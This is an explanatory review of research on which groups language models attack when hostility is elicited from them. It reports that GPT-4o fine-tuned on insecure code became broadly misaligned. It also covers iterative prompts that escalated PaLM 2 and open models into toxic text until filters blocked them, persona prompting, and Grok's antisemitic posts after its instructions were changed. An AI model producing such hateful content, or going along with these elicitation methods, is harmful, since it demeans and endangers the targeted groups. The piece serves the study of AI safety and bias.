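# Why hostility elicited from language models concentrates on particular target groups

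## How hostility is drawn out of a model and how its targets are counted

Berg and Rosenblatt reported in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025) that a language model given extra training on code with security holes produced hateful text about some groups of people much more often than others. Such code is not about any group of people, so the difference must come from somewhere else.

*Elicited hostility* is hateful, demeaning or violent text that a model writes about a group because someone altered, prompted or pressed it. The *target group* is the people the text attacks, who may not be the people the prompt named. Treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion in the published figures.

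### How a model learns to refuse, and how that can come undone

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains. The text includes encyclopedias and novels, but also propaganda and abuse. A model with only this training is a *base model*. It continues whatever text it receives, so when given the opening of a hateful forum post, it tends to write more hateful text, just as it would continue a news article.

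Developers then train the model on selected examples of good answers until it behaves like an assistant. Part of this is *safety training*, which teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful output. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sort answers to harmful requests into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or an ethical caveat. Their *refusal rate* is the share of these answers that are full refusals.

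Some refusals come from separate filters, which can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. Testing a commercial chatbot therefore means testing the model and its safeguards together, and a blocked answer may reveal little about the model itself.

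*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to a job, and some developers sell it as a service to outsiders. Berg and Rosenblatt's fine-tuning took twenty minutes and cost ten dollars. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior well outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security vulnerability and no comment on it. The altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers, some praising Nazi ideology, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The unaltered GPT-4o gave none. With GPT-4.1, from 2025, the share of harmful answers rose to about 50%.

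*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. The task need not involve code; OpenAI reported a similar result after training a model to give wrong advice about car maintenance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition so far. Both the question and the bad content must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the change must not be merely a loss of competence. The last condition excludes damaged models that ramble offensively without having acquired any new disposition.

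Emergent misalignment also differs from the removal of refusals. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models to stop refusing, and these complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. A skew toward certain target groups measured in one kind of model may therefore not appear in the other.

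### The routes to a hostile output

Researchers elicit hostility in roughly five ways, which differ in how much of the hostility the prompt already supplies.

One way to draw out hostility is to ask an altered model neutral questions. Betley and colleagues used eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Berg and Rosenblatt asked more than 10,000 questions about the futures the model preferred for various groups. The researchers don't ask for hatred, so any that appears comes from the model and the alteration together. But hostile answers can be rare, and a small set of questions then gives unstable numbers. Domingues and colleagues use 3,202 test items for this reason, though many of these press for a particular kind of bad behaviour. To check that the prompts alone did not explain the results, they fine-tuned matching models on the same training prompts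 with harmless answers, and those models showed almost no shift.

Sentence completion is an older method, in which a researcher supplies the start of a sentence about a person or group and the model finishes it. It needs no chat format, so it works on base models. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of text that models tailor to different audiences, cites two early examples. The title of the first, *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), has the form of such a completion. The second, *HONEST* (2021), is a measure of hurtful completions.

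A third method is to ask the model for hostile content outright. Khorramrouz and Levy took 800 harmful requests that could apply to anybody and inserted each of 41 groups into each request, which gave 32,800 prompts. They put these to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Because matching prompts differ only in the group named, a difference in the answers is hard to attribute to other wording. The design mainly tests the models' safeguards and cannot show that a model would turn hostile unasked.

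Repeatedly asking a model to intensify a text can draw out stronger hostility. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) started from a mild statement about one of 1,266 religious, national or ethnic groups, asked the model to make it more toxic, and returned each result with the same request. They stopped when a safety filter blocked the exchange or the text repeated itself. They first tested PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, with its adjustable filters at the weakest setting. Several smaller open models also complied, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not. The instructions allowed the model to bring in new groups of its own choosing, which matters for counting targets.

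Finally, a researcher can assign the model a persona, which is an instruction to answer as a particular person or type of person. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*. They combined personas with 240 social groups and six wordings of the request, from neutral to openly malicious, and collected over 1.4 million texts. Some pairings of persona and group raised toxicity more than fortyfold over the model's default, though the increase may be that large partly because the default was very low.

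Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2025, when xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok to encourage politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic messages (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). No one had retrained the model to produce hatred. A few lines of instruction and the material Grok draws on probably both contributed.

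### Two counts that are easy to confuse

The *named-target rate* is the share of responses that are hostile to a group when the prompt names that group. If a researcher asks 1,000 questions about group A and 100 of the answers are hostile to A, the named-target rate for A is 10%.

The *free-choice share* is the share of hostile outputs that attack a given group when the model picks the target. For example, if a model gives 200 hostile answers to questions that name no group, and 90 of those answers attack group A, the free-choice share for A is 45%.

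The two can rank groups differently, as these invented figures for three groups show.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers per 1,000 prompts that name the group | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Named-target rate | 10% | 4% | 12% |
| Attacks among 200 hostile outputs with a free choice of target | 90 | 30 | 2 |
| Free-choice share | 45% | 15% | 1% |

Group C is treated worst when a prompt names it, but almost never appears otherwise. This could easily happen to a small community if the model has learned little about it and most of that is bad. The claim that a model "attacks A most" is therefore true only when prompts don't name the group.

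A free-choice share also doesn't show how much hostility the model produced. Ninety attacks out of 200 and nine out of 20 both give 45%, though the first is ten times as many attacks. The share for one group can also rise because attacks on another group fell. A named-target rate has neither problem, but it depends on whether refusals are included in the total. If a model refuses 600 of 1,000 prompts about a group and answers 100 with hostility, the rate is 10% of all prompts or 25% of those it answered. Domingues and colleagues use both conventions. They count toxic content over all coherent responses, including refusals, because refusing is the right response to those prompts. They count discrimination only over the prompts that the model answered, because a refusal leaves nothing to compare with the reference answer.

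A third figure is sometimes mistaken for a free-choice share. A researcher pools the hostile outputs from prompts that named groups and reports the share that concern each one. With 2,000 prompts about A, 500 about B and a 5% rate of hostile outputs for both, A accounts for 100 of the 125 hostile outputs, or 80%, only because the researcher asked about A four times as often.

Liu and colleagues name a group in every prompt, so their work measures named-target rates. Dutta and colleagues mix named targets with free choice, because the first text names a group and the model may then add others. Their clearest evidence of free choice is that PaLM 2's outputs often attacked groups that never appeared in a starting text, such as women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examined about 190,000 outputs from the same project, all from the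 2023 model Mistral 7B, and found attacks on people with mental health conditions, whom no starting text had mentioned either.

Both counts require somebody to decide whom a text attacks. That falls to a *judge*, a classifier or a second language model that decides whether an output is hostile and sometimes also names the target. Magu and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, list every group under attack and separate these from groups that the text merely mentions. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a project on recognising toxic text and its targets, the judge must pick the one group that the text most directly addresses, and must answer "other" when several groups come under attack and none dominates. A rant against three minorities adds to three tallies under the first rule and possibly to none under the second. (Where one output can have several targets, free-choice shares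 add up to more than 100%.)

The target of a hostile output is sometimes hard to identify. Dutta and colleagues checked 300 PaLM 2 outputs that contained words for killing, and in 4.3% the model attributed the hatred to someone else, accusing one group of saying terrible things about another. Either group could be the target, or both. Berg and Rosenblatt had a related difficulty with prompts about white people, because some answers expressed hatred of white people and others expressed white supremacy. Counting by the group named in the prompt would record both kinds as hostility to white people, although the white supremacist answers were hostile to non-white people.

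### What counts as hostility

Stereotype, negative regard and refusal all sit close to hostility, and studies often report one where a reader expects another.

A stereotype is a general claim about what members of a group are like. It may be flattering, such as the claim that people from a certain country are good at mathematics. Hostility doesn't require a stereotype. For example, a wish that some group would disappear makes no claim about what its members are like. *Regard* is whether a sentence presents a group positively, neutrally or negatively. A sentence that describes a member of a group as unemployed and in debt shows negative regard, but it would not usually be called hate.

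Many datasets put several kinds of harmful content under one label. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of posts labelled by people inside and outside the attacked groups, "toxic language" covers abuse, stereotyping and hate speech. The toxicity label in *Something Just Like TRuST* includes negative stereotyping as well as threats. If a model mostly repeats stereotypes about one group but produces calls to kill another, the two groups can therefore score equally high. Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, score abusive content, discrimination and refusal separately.

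Refusal is a different kind of measurement because it records what a model declined to write. A high refusal rate for a group does not show how vicious the remaining answers are. Partial refusals are hard to classify because they contain both hateful text and an apology. Dutta and colleagues found disclaimers in 15.3% of the same sample of 300 violent outputs. Researchers who disagree about whether to count those outputs as hostile will get different rates from identical data.

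### Four possible causes

Several of the following explanations could be true at once, in different proportions for different groups and models.

According to the training-text explanation, pretraining data contains more hostile writing about some groups than others, and the model reproduces this pattern. Dutta and colleagues explain PaLM 2's repeated choice of the same groups this way.

The character explanation builds on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects one. If so, altering or prompting a model could bring out a hostile character, along with that character's usual hatreds.

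According to the safety-training explanation, the examples that teach a model to refuse cover attacks on some groups more fully than attacks on others, so the model is more likely to produce hostility toward groups with less *safety-training coverage*. Consistent with this, Khorramrouz and Levy found that refusal rates vary with the group in the request.

According to the measurement explanation, prompts and judges create part of the skew. This may be true, since the eight models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) were on average better at detecting hate against LGBTQ+ people than hate against women.

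## Which groups have been targeted most in the main experiments

Jews were the most targeted group or close to it in two experiments from 2024 and 2025, which used different models and different methods of eliciting hostility. The ranking of other groups is much less settled. Muslims drew the most hostility in the best-known early test, while women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people appear mainly in experiments where the model could introduce its own targets.

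### GPT-4o after training on insecure code

Berg and Rosenblatt are the research director and chief executive of AE Studio, a company that sells AI alignment services. In an experiment published in June 2025, they trained GPT-4o on the same kind of insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, then compared the altered model's answers about the futures of different groups.

In *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*, Al-Sibai describes extreme answers, including calls for new pogroms against Jews and fantasies about killing ethnic groups, but also about hidden access to White House computers and the collapse of American technology companies to China's benefit. Hatred of particular groups was therefore one part of a wider hostility. The answers followed no single bigoted ideology, and not all were this violent.

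Berg and Rosenblatt's main finding was that Jews drew extremely hostile content more often than any other group, at nearly five times the rate of negative content about Black people. They reported figures of 10% for Arabs, 7% for Muslims and under 5% for several other groups, but gave no percentage for Jews. If all these figures came from the same measure, the rate would have to be above 10% for Jews and above roughly 2% for Black people.

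It isn't clear that the figures all come from one measure. "Extremely hostile" and "negative" could be two names for the same label, or the extremely hostile answers could be the worst of the negative ones. In the second case, the comparison sets a strict count for Jews against a loose count for Black people. The true gap would then be wider than fivefold, because negative answers about Jews must be at least as common as extremely hostile ones.

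Retellings have made this harder to follow. Al-Sibai writes of hatred toward both groups, as if there were one measure. The Yeshiva World's *AI vs. Jews* quotes a report by the researcher Julia Senkfor, which changes the measure to "severely harmful outputs". The Jerusalem Post, which also summarises Senkfor's report, calls the model GPT-4 and says the researchers asked their questions to fine-tune it, although the questions came after the fine-tuning. These accounts all describe the same experiment, so they add no independent support.

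The questions named specific groups, including Jews, Christians, Hispanics, Asians and Arabs, according to The Jerusalem Post. The results are therefore closest to named-target rates. They show how the altered GPT-4o answered when asked about Jews, but not whether it would bring up Jews when asked about something else. Jews were also not the most targeted group on every reading of the results. Berg and Rosenblatt thought the prompts about white people gave the most concerning outputs overall, though these included white supremacist answers, which attacked other groups.

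AE Studio put the model's answers on a project website, where readers soon found odd labels. On frontpage, a site that republishes discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, one reader said that some answers filed as antisemitic only repeated the question or wished for everybody to get along. This reader also thought there was too little data and suspected that a language model had done the sorting. Another reader found a wish to open a community centre filed under Christian supremacy. Someone replied that a friendly sentence can be antisemitic as an answer to certain questions. That is true, but it is a weak defence here because AE Studio's questions were supposed to be neutral.

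Another reader objected that there was no research paper and that AE Studio sells the kind of service that such a result creates demand for. Someone else doubted the website's conclusion that current alignment methods are cosmetic, since the experiment could equally mean that different kinds of good behaviour are linked and fail together. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between groups.

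Sample size is probably not the main problem. If AE Studio asked 1,000 questions about each of ten groups, rates of 20% and 4% would have margins of error of about 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points, so chance would be a poor explanation for the fivefold gap. The 3-point difference between Arabs and Muslims would be much less certain, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

Wrong labels are a bigger worry, although they don't necessarily exaggerate the gap. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless answers about every group, true rates of 20% and 4% would appear as 24% and 8.8%, making a fivefold gap look less than threefold. The errors could create a gap only if they were more common in answers about Jews, and readers found too few examples to tell whether they were. The experiment is decent evidence that Jews ranked first for this altered model, but weak evidence of the size of the gap.

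### PaLM 2 and the groups it added

The toxicity rabbit hole, in which Dutta and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to make its own text more toxic, covers far more groups. They started with 50 religions, 193 nationalities and 1,023 ethnic groups, or 1,266 groups in total. For each group, they wrote one opening statement saying that its members are nice people and another saying that they are not. They ran each statement on PaLM 2 under 30 combinations of two settings that control how varied the model's wording is, for a total of 75,960 runs.

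In 70,477 of the runs (about 93%), PaLM 2 produced at least one version of the statement that was more toxic. The exchanges lasted 5.1 steps on average, and their length depended on the kind of group.

| Starting groups | Number of groups | Runs | First requests that PaLM 2 blocked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 50 | 3,000 | 23.8% | 3.53 |
| Nationalities | 193 | 11,580 | 10.75% | 5.01 |
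| Ethnic groups | 1,023 | 61,380 | 5.41% | 5.21 |

PaLM 2 blocked the first request more than four times as often for religions as for ethnic groups, many of which are small minorities. The filter rated the request and the answer together, on six scales such as violence and derogatory content, and blocked the pair if any rating was high. The higher blocking rate could therefore mean that the filter was stricter about religions or that PaLM 2's first answers about them were worse, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well the model protects each kind of group. The number of steps is also hard to interpret, because a long run may contain vicious text that the filter missed or text that never became very bad.

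Dutta and colleagues found plenty of vicious text among the nearly 80% of outputs that PaLM 2's own safety system did not rate "dangerous". About 65% of the outputs contained a phrase such as "should be" or "need to", often followed by words for extermination, although none of the opening statements mentioned violence.

The instructions invited PaLM 2 to add target groups, but the model chose which ones, so its additions are more informative than the groups it was given. Women, immigrants and LGBTQ+ people were among the most frequent targets, though none of them were starting groups. The model also frequently attacked disabled people.

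Jews were on the starting list, which makes their ranking harder to interpret. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers, said in 2025 that Jews were among the top three groups the models attacked, even in runs that began with a very different group. According to The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism*, which repeats his remarks from CNN, the attacks on Jews would start within the second or third step. Even if Jews were on both the religious and the ethnic list, they would have been the starting group in only 120 of the 75,960 runs (about 0.16%), so nearly all of the attacks on them must have come in runs that began with another group.

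Dutta and colleagues count targets relative to the number of steps, so their ranking reflects both how often PaLM 2 introduced a group and how long that group stayed in the text. Each output became the next input, so a group that appeared at the second step could easily remain until the run ended. It would then score higher than a group that entered late, even if the model introduced both equally often. Counting only a group's first appearance in each run would measure how often the model introduced it, regardless of how long it stayed.

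### Different groups, different attacks

The hostility differed in content as well as quantity. Dutta and colleagues trained a word embedding on PaLM 2's toxic outputs. A word embedding places words close together when they tend to appear among similar words. They then looked up the ten words nearest to each of several group names.

The neighbours of "Jews" included words for greed, scheming and parasites, and those of "Muslims" included words for terrorism and fanaticism. For Christians, Hindus and Sikhs, the neighbours were mostly the names of other religions. These groups also appeared in hostile text but had no comparable set of insults of their own. Atheists were in between, with a few words for godlessness and immorality.

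Women appeared near words for cooking, childrearing and irrationality, and LGBT people near words for mental illness and perversion. The words closest to disabled people included "burden" and terms for euthanasia. PaLM 2's outputs often called for taking rights away, and the most common verbs after phrases such as "should not be allowed to" were vote, marry, adopt, live and transition. Calls to exterminate or deport Jews were a central theme in the attacks on them.

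A single toxicity score would hide most of these differences. An output that calls women irrational and one that calls for killing Jews can both count as hostile, and a table of totals would count them equally. The embedding shows which words occur together, but not how many outputs attack each group. It can show that Jews were attacked in a different way from Christians, but not that they were attacked more.

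Attacks on Jews also often involved the Holocaust. Dutta and colleagues had Mistral, one of the models under test, judge whether 10,484 outputs containing the word misrepresented the event. It flagged 94.9% of them, which either denied the Holocaust or blamed Jews for it. Using a model to judge this kind of text is risky, but the researchers also read 200 outputs and reached a similar result.

### How far other models behaved like PaLM 2

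Dutta and colleagues collected 1,344,391 responses from PaLM 2 and nine smaller open models, mostly from 2023 (Alpaca, Dolly, Guanaco, Mistral, MPT, Tulu, Vicuna, WizardLM and Zephyr). All ten could refuse at least some requests. The responses again included antisemitism, racism, misogyny, Islamophobia and hostility to gay, trans and disabled people.

The researchers compared the models by converting their outputs into numerical representations of meaning and measuring how close these were. PaLM 2 was closest to Tulu and Mistral, while Guanaco, Zephyr and Alpaca were closer to one another. The researchers connect this with the worry that models built on similar data and designs may all harm the same people.

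The similarity is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because every model received the same instruction and the same kind of opening statement, which would make the outputs alike anyway. The measure also compares whole collections of text, so two models could use very similar language about different groups and still score as close. The ten models are also not independent cases, because several of them, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco, are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

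The models differed in finer details. The share of outputs with phrases such as "should be" or "must be", which demand that something be done to a group, ranged from 20% for Alpaca to 73% for Mistral. The researchers also compared how common five slurs were, relative to other words, in the outputs of PaLM 2, Mistral and Tulu. The slur against Black people was about equally common in all three, but the frequency of the slurs against Jewish, gay, lesbian and trans people varied. Only PaLM 2 used a German word for "subhumans" that the Nazis favoured, though the other models could put it in a sentence when asked.

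GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 resisted the procedure, so there is no list of targets for either. A study that depends on compliance can provide a good deal of evidence about weakly defended models, but almost none about which groups a well-defended model would attack if its defences failed. The AE Studio experiment is useful partly because fine-tuning overcame this resistance in a stronger model.

The method can also produce hostility toward groups that rarely come up in discussions of hate speech. Dutta and colleagues give examples of violent text about both American Democrats and Republicans. A model's willingness to write something hateful about a group on request is therefore weak evidence that it is especially hostile toward that group. Google strengthened PaLM 2's safeguards after hearing of the results, and the researchers point out that such changes make a study of a commercial model hard to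 repeat.

### Mental health groups in Mistral's outputs

In 2025, Magu and colleagues reanalyzed the Mistral 7B part of this material to study hostility toward people with mental health conditions. That part consists of 15,401 runs with about 12 outputs each. The judge listed the attacked groups under 24,699 different names, many of them variants of each other. The researchers merged variants by hand among the 2,500 most common names. Those names, about a tenth of the list, accounted for 92.4% of all mentions, so Mistral's hostility was heavily concentrated even though it reached a very large number of groups.

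They then identified the mental health groups using 390 terms from an international classification of diseases, Wikipedia and everyday speech. After removing false matches such as "mental health professionals", they had 195 names, including people with depression and people with schizophrenia.

The next step was to build a network in which each group is a point. A link runs from one group to another when one output attacks the first group and the next output in the same run attacks the second. For example, an attack on immigrants followed by an attack on people with bipolar disorder creates a link from immigrants to people with bipolar disorder. Links that occur often count for more. The final network had 24,184 groups and 663,433 links.

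| Measure | What it captures | Mental health groups (mean) | All other groups (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | How many other groups a group has links with, as a proportion | 0.0053 | 0.0022 |
| Weighted degree | Number of links, counting repeats | 952 | 371 |
| Closeness | How few steps it takes to reach the group | 0.712 | 0.628 |
| PageRank | How often a random walk through the links arrives at the group | 0.000083 | 0.000041 |
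| Betweenness | How often the group lies on the shortest path between two others | 0.000010 | 0.000073 |

Mental health groups scored higher on the first four measures. The differences are moderate in size but very unlikely to be due to chance. For closeness, a randomly chosen mental health group would score higher than a randomly chosen other group about 63% of the time. Betweenness did not differ significantly. Magu and colleagues conclude that Mistral reached mental health groups easily and returned to them often, but did not use them as a bridge from one set of targets to another.

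This result compares mental health groups with the average of 23,989 other names, most of which turn up very rarely, so it doesn't show that Mistral attacked people with mental health conditions more than Jews, Muslims or women. Mean betweenness is seven times higher for the other groups, yet a test that compares ranks shows no difference, as would happen if a few very prominent groups pulled up the average for thousands of obscure ones. Mental health groups made up 0.8% of the names and about 2% of the total link weight, so they were overrepresented but still a small part of the whole.

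Lists in the outputs may also raise the scores. Mistral's outputs often attacked one diagnosis after another, adding people with ADHD or PTSD to the groups already abused. An output that names ten groups creates links from all ten to every group in the next output, so a diagnosis that appears in long lists will look well connected even if no output discusses it at length. Consistent with this, Magu and colleagues found mental health groups bunched together in the network, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7, where 0 would mean an even spread.

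Text about mental health groups contained more labelling, the part of stigma that marks people out by a name or category, than text about the groups that started the runs. Part of this difference may arise because a diagnosis is already a label. The firmest result is that Mistral brought up mental health groups on its own often enough for them to stand out from the long list of minor targets.

### GPT-3 and Muslims

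The best-known early result comes from *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), which tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The model completed sentences that began with two Muslims walking into a place, and 66% of the completions contained violence. When the prompt named members of other religions instead, between 5% and 15% did.

Adding flattering descriptions of Muslims to the prompt reduced the rate of violent completions from 66% to as low as 20%, which was still higher than the rate for the other religions. The test usefully changes only one word between conditions, but it relies on a very narrow type of sentence that resembles the start of a joke or a news report.

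In most of the violent completions, Muslims committed the violence. This hostile stereotype broadly counts as elicited hostility, but it differs from a call for violence against Muslims. In the later experiments, the worst outputs about Jews called for violence against them. Comparing the 66% for Muslims in GPT-3 with a figure for Jews in GPT-4o would therefore confuse two kinds of hostility.

GPT-3 was also a base model, or close to one, so its 66% is weak evidence about a chatbot with years of safety training. The association was still present two or three years later in PaLM 2's outputs, where "terrorists" was the nearest neighbour of "Muslims". But PaLM 2 had been instructed to be toxic, whereas GPT-3 was given an innocent half-sentence. Later models seem to produce the stereotype less readily, but there is less reason to think they have lost it.

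### What recurs and what does not

Only a few groups appear in enough of these experiments to allow a comparison, and even for them the measures differ.

| | GPT-3 (published 2021) | PaLM 2 (published 2024) | GPT-4o after fine-tuning (published 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | Violence in 5–15% of completions, like the other non-Muslim religions | Among the top three targets, including in runs that began with another group | Most extremely hostile content |
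| Muslims | Violence in 66% of completions | Closely associated with terrorism | 7% |
| Black people | Not in this comparison | Stereotypes of laziness and violence | Negative content at about a fifth of the rate of extremely hostile content for Jews |

The targeting of Jews is the most consistent finding in the two later columns. It appears both in answers to neutral questions that named Jews and in runs where the model added them to an attack on someone else. Different people built the two experiments, and only one altered the model, so the same error is unlikely to have affected both. Still, there are only two experiments, and there are doubts about how each counted its results. GPT-3's completions show no such pattern, though a test that looks for violence would miss most antisemitic stereotypes, which tend to concern money and power.

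A different kind of test provides some further support. The Jerusalem Post reports that researchers asked models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families how far they agreed with 86 statements in six categories related to antisemitism and bias against Israel. All but GPT showed more bias on conspiracy theories about Jews than on other conspiracy theories. Agreeing with a statement is much milder than writing a violent attack, and most of the test included no comparison group. Still, nobody had altered these models or told them to be toxic.

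Public incidents can't show what share of all hostile outputs targets each group, because only some outputs reach the news. The Week recalls that Microsoft's chatbot Tay denied the Holocaust in 2016 after users prodded it, and Grok's antisemitic posts followed nine years later. The two cases make it plausible that antisemitism surfaces readily in failures outside the laboratory. But a chatbot that praises Hitler is probably much more likely to make headlines than one that insults a small ethnic minority in a private conversation.

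Muslims ranked far above other religious groups in the GPT-3 results but well below Jews in the altered GPT-4o results. This difference may partly reflect a real change in the models, but part of it must come from a change in what the researchers counted, since the GPT-3 figure largely covers portrayals of Muslims as attackers.

The amount of hostility toward Black people depended on the method. In the AE Studio experiment, the altered GPT-4o produced much less negative content about Black people than about Jews. In the rabbit hole outputs, racism was a major theme across several models, and the slur against Black people was the only one whose frequency hardly varied between the three models compared. Whatever limited negative content about Black people in the altered GPT-4o did not stop a weaker model from producing it when told to be toxic.

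Women, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, disabled people and people with mental health conditions became targets when a model could add groups itself. A test that names only religions could not have shown this. Some of these groups might rank above Jews or Muslims in a test that asked one altered model the same neutral questions about every group. Most of the 1,023 ethnic groups in the rabbit hole study had weak protection when the prompt named them, but that doesn't mean models often target them when the prompt doesn't name them.

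None of the main experiments used a model newer than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and the rabbit hole models are older still. The same ranking of groups may not hold for the models of late 2026. The prompts were also in English, and the ranking may not carry over to other languages.

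## The training-text explanation: how often a group is mentioned and what is said about it

The training-text explanation is hard to dispute in its weak form, which is that a language model learns almost everything it can write about a group from its pretraining text. The altered GPT-4o can't have learned its hostile claims from insecure code, so it must have learned them earlier.

The stronger form predicts that the groups that attract the most hostile writing in the training text should also attract the most hostile output. One version ties hostile output to how often people write about a group. The other ties it to *stereotype density*, the share of text about a group that contains hostile or stereotyped claims.

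### The case for each version

A model is unlikely to bring up a group that hardly appears in its training text. A name that appears often and in many contexts is a likely next word in many contexts, including hostile ones. This fits the outputs of Mistral 7B, in which a small share of the target names accounted for most of the mentions. But if frequency were the only factor, Christians should also have been a leading target, because people write about them so often. They were not a leading target in any of the main experiments.

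Stereotype density explains that case better. Most text about Christians is ordinary, whereas much writing about Jews, especially older writing, is hostile. Conspiracy theories probably matter more than their volume suggests, because they attach one group to many subjects. A writer who blames Jews for a bank failure may also blame them for a war, and a model trained on such text learns to link both subjects to Jews. That would help explain why PaLM 2 attacked Jews in runs that began with a different group.

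Old books and newspapers are another source of prejudice. It often appears in respectable prose, so a filter that removes abusive websites would probably let it through. Much of this writing is also out of copyright, which makes it easy to collect.

### Frequency and density predict different measures

Suppose the training text contains 1,000,000 sentences about group X, 2% of them hostile, and 50,000 sentences about group Y, 20% of them hostile.

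| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about the group | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of those sentences that are hostile | 2% | 20% |
| Hostile sentences | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Predicted named-target rate | 2% | 20% |
| Predicted free-choice share | 67% | 33% |

Suppose a model's training text has twenty times as many sentences about group X as about group Y, and 2% of the sentences about X are hostile, compared with 20% of those about Y. When a prompt names a group, the model continues a text about that group, so the share of hostile sentences matters. The model should therefore produce hostile text about Y ten times as often as about X. When the model has started a hostile passage and can pick any target, the total number of hostile sentences matters instead. X has twice as many, so the model should pick X twice as often.

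X has 20 times as many sentences as Y, and those sentences are a tenth as likely to be hostile, so the free-choice ratio is 20 × 1/10 = 2. How often a group is mentioned therefore has a large effect on free-choice shares and, on this simple account, none on named-target rates. If less than 1% of the sentences about X were hostile, X would have fewer than 10,000 hostile sentences and Y would lead on both measures.

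Explaining the main experiments therefore requires measuring different things in the training text. Berg and Rosenblatt's questions named each group, so the high rate they found for Jews should depend on stereotype density. PaLM 2's tendency to add women and immigrants should depend on the total amount of hostile text about them, which could be large even if most text about women is harmless.

### When a model would not mirror its text

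The arithmetic assumes that hostile continuations are as common in the model's output as in the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes a model toward this because matching the frequencies in the text reduces its prediction errors, but a base model could still depart from the simple prediction in several ways.

A prompt never draws on all of the training text equally. Suppose 10,000 of the sentences about Y come from hateful forums and 9,000 of those are hostile, while only 1,000 of the other 40,000 are. The overall density of hostile sentences is still 20%, but a prompt written like a forum post would draw on text that is 90% hostile, and one written like an encyclopedia entry would draw on text that is 2.5% hostile. A small body of conspiratorial writing could therefore have a large effect on responses to prompts that resemble it and almost none on responses to others.

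The settings for generating text can also exaggerate a preference. Many systems have a setting called temperature, and lowering it makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 67% as its next target and Y a probability of 33%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 80% and 20%. At the lowest setting, the model names X every time, even though a third of the hostile sentences in its training text were about Y.

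Developers also remove some documents and repeat others, so a count from the open web may not match a given model's training text. Most commercial developers don't publish that text, which makes the prediction hard to check for the models in the main experiments.

### Counting words and regard in Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled more than 3 million English documents from it and measured how their sentences portray different groups.

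The researchers first had to find sentences about people. A keyword search alone would also return sentences about other things, because "Asian" can describe a style of cooking and "blind" can describe a date. They listed 97 keywords in ten classes, such as race, religion and disability, and trained a small classifier to recognise when a keyword refers to people. Its training labels came from Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model. The classifier and Mixtral agreed moderately well, scoring about 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a smaller check, human annotators agreed with each other about as well.

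The researchers then looked for words that go with particular groups. For a word *w* and a group *a*, the basic association score is

*p(w | a)* ÷ the average of *p(w | a)* over all groups in the class,

where *p(w | a)* is the probability that the word appears in a sentence about the group. If a word appeared in 3 of every 1,000 sentences about one group, and in 1 of every 1,000 on average, its score for that group would be 3.

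The highest-scoring words for Arabs were mostly proper nouns and related words, such as "Palestinian", "Syrian" and "Lebanon", because the score is highest for words that appear with only one group. In a class of five groups, such a word gets the maximum score of 5, even if it is fairly rare. Place names are often tied to one group, whereas insults and accusations tend to spread across several. The score therefore measures how distinctive a word is of the text about a group, which may have little to do with hostility.

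The score also doesn't reflect how a sentence uses a word. "Supremacist" scored highly for white people, but the score can't be used to distinguish a sentence that condemns white supremacists from one that praises them.

Udagawa and colleagues therefore added regard. A second classifier labelled each sentence as positive, neutral or negative toward the group, and the new score is the smaller of two numbers:

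- the basic association score
- the share of sentences containing both *w* and *a* that have a given regard label, divided by the average share across the three labels.

The three shares always add up to 100%, so their average is a third. If 80% of the sentences that contain a word and a group are negative, the second number is 0.8 ÷ (1/3) = 2.4. A word must be both distinctive and usually negative to score highly, because its score is the smaller of the two numbers. A country name with an association score of 4 would score 0.9 if only 30% of its sentences were negative.

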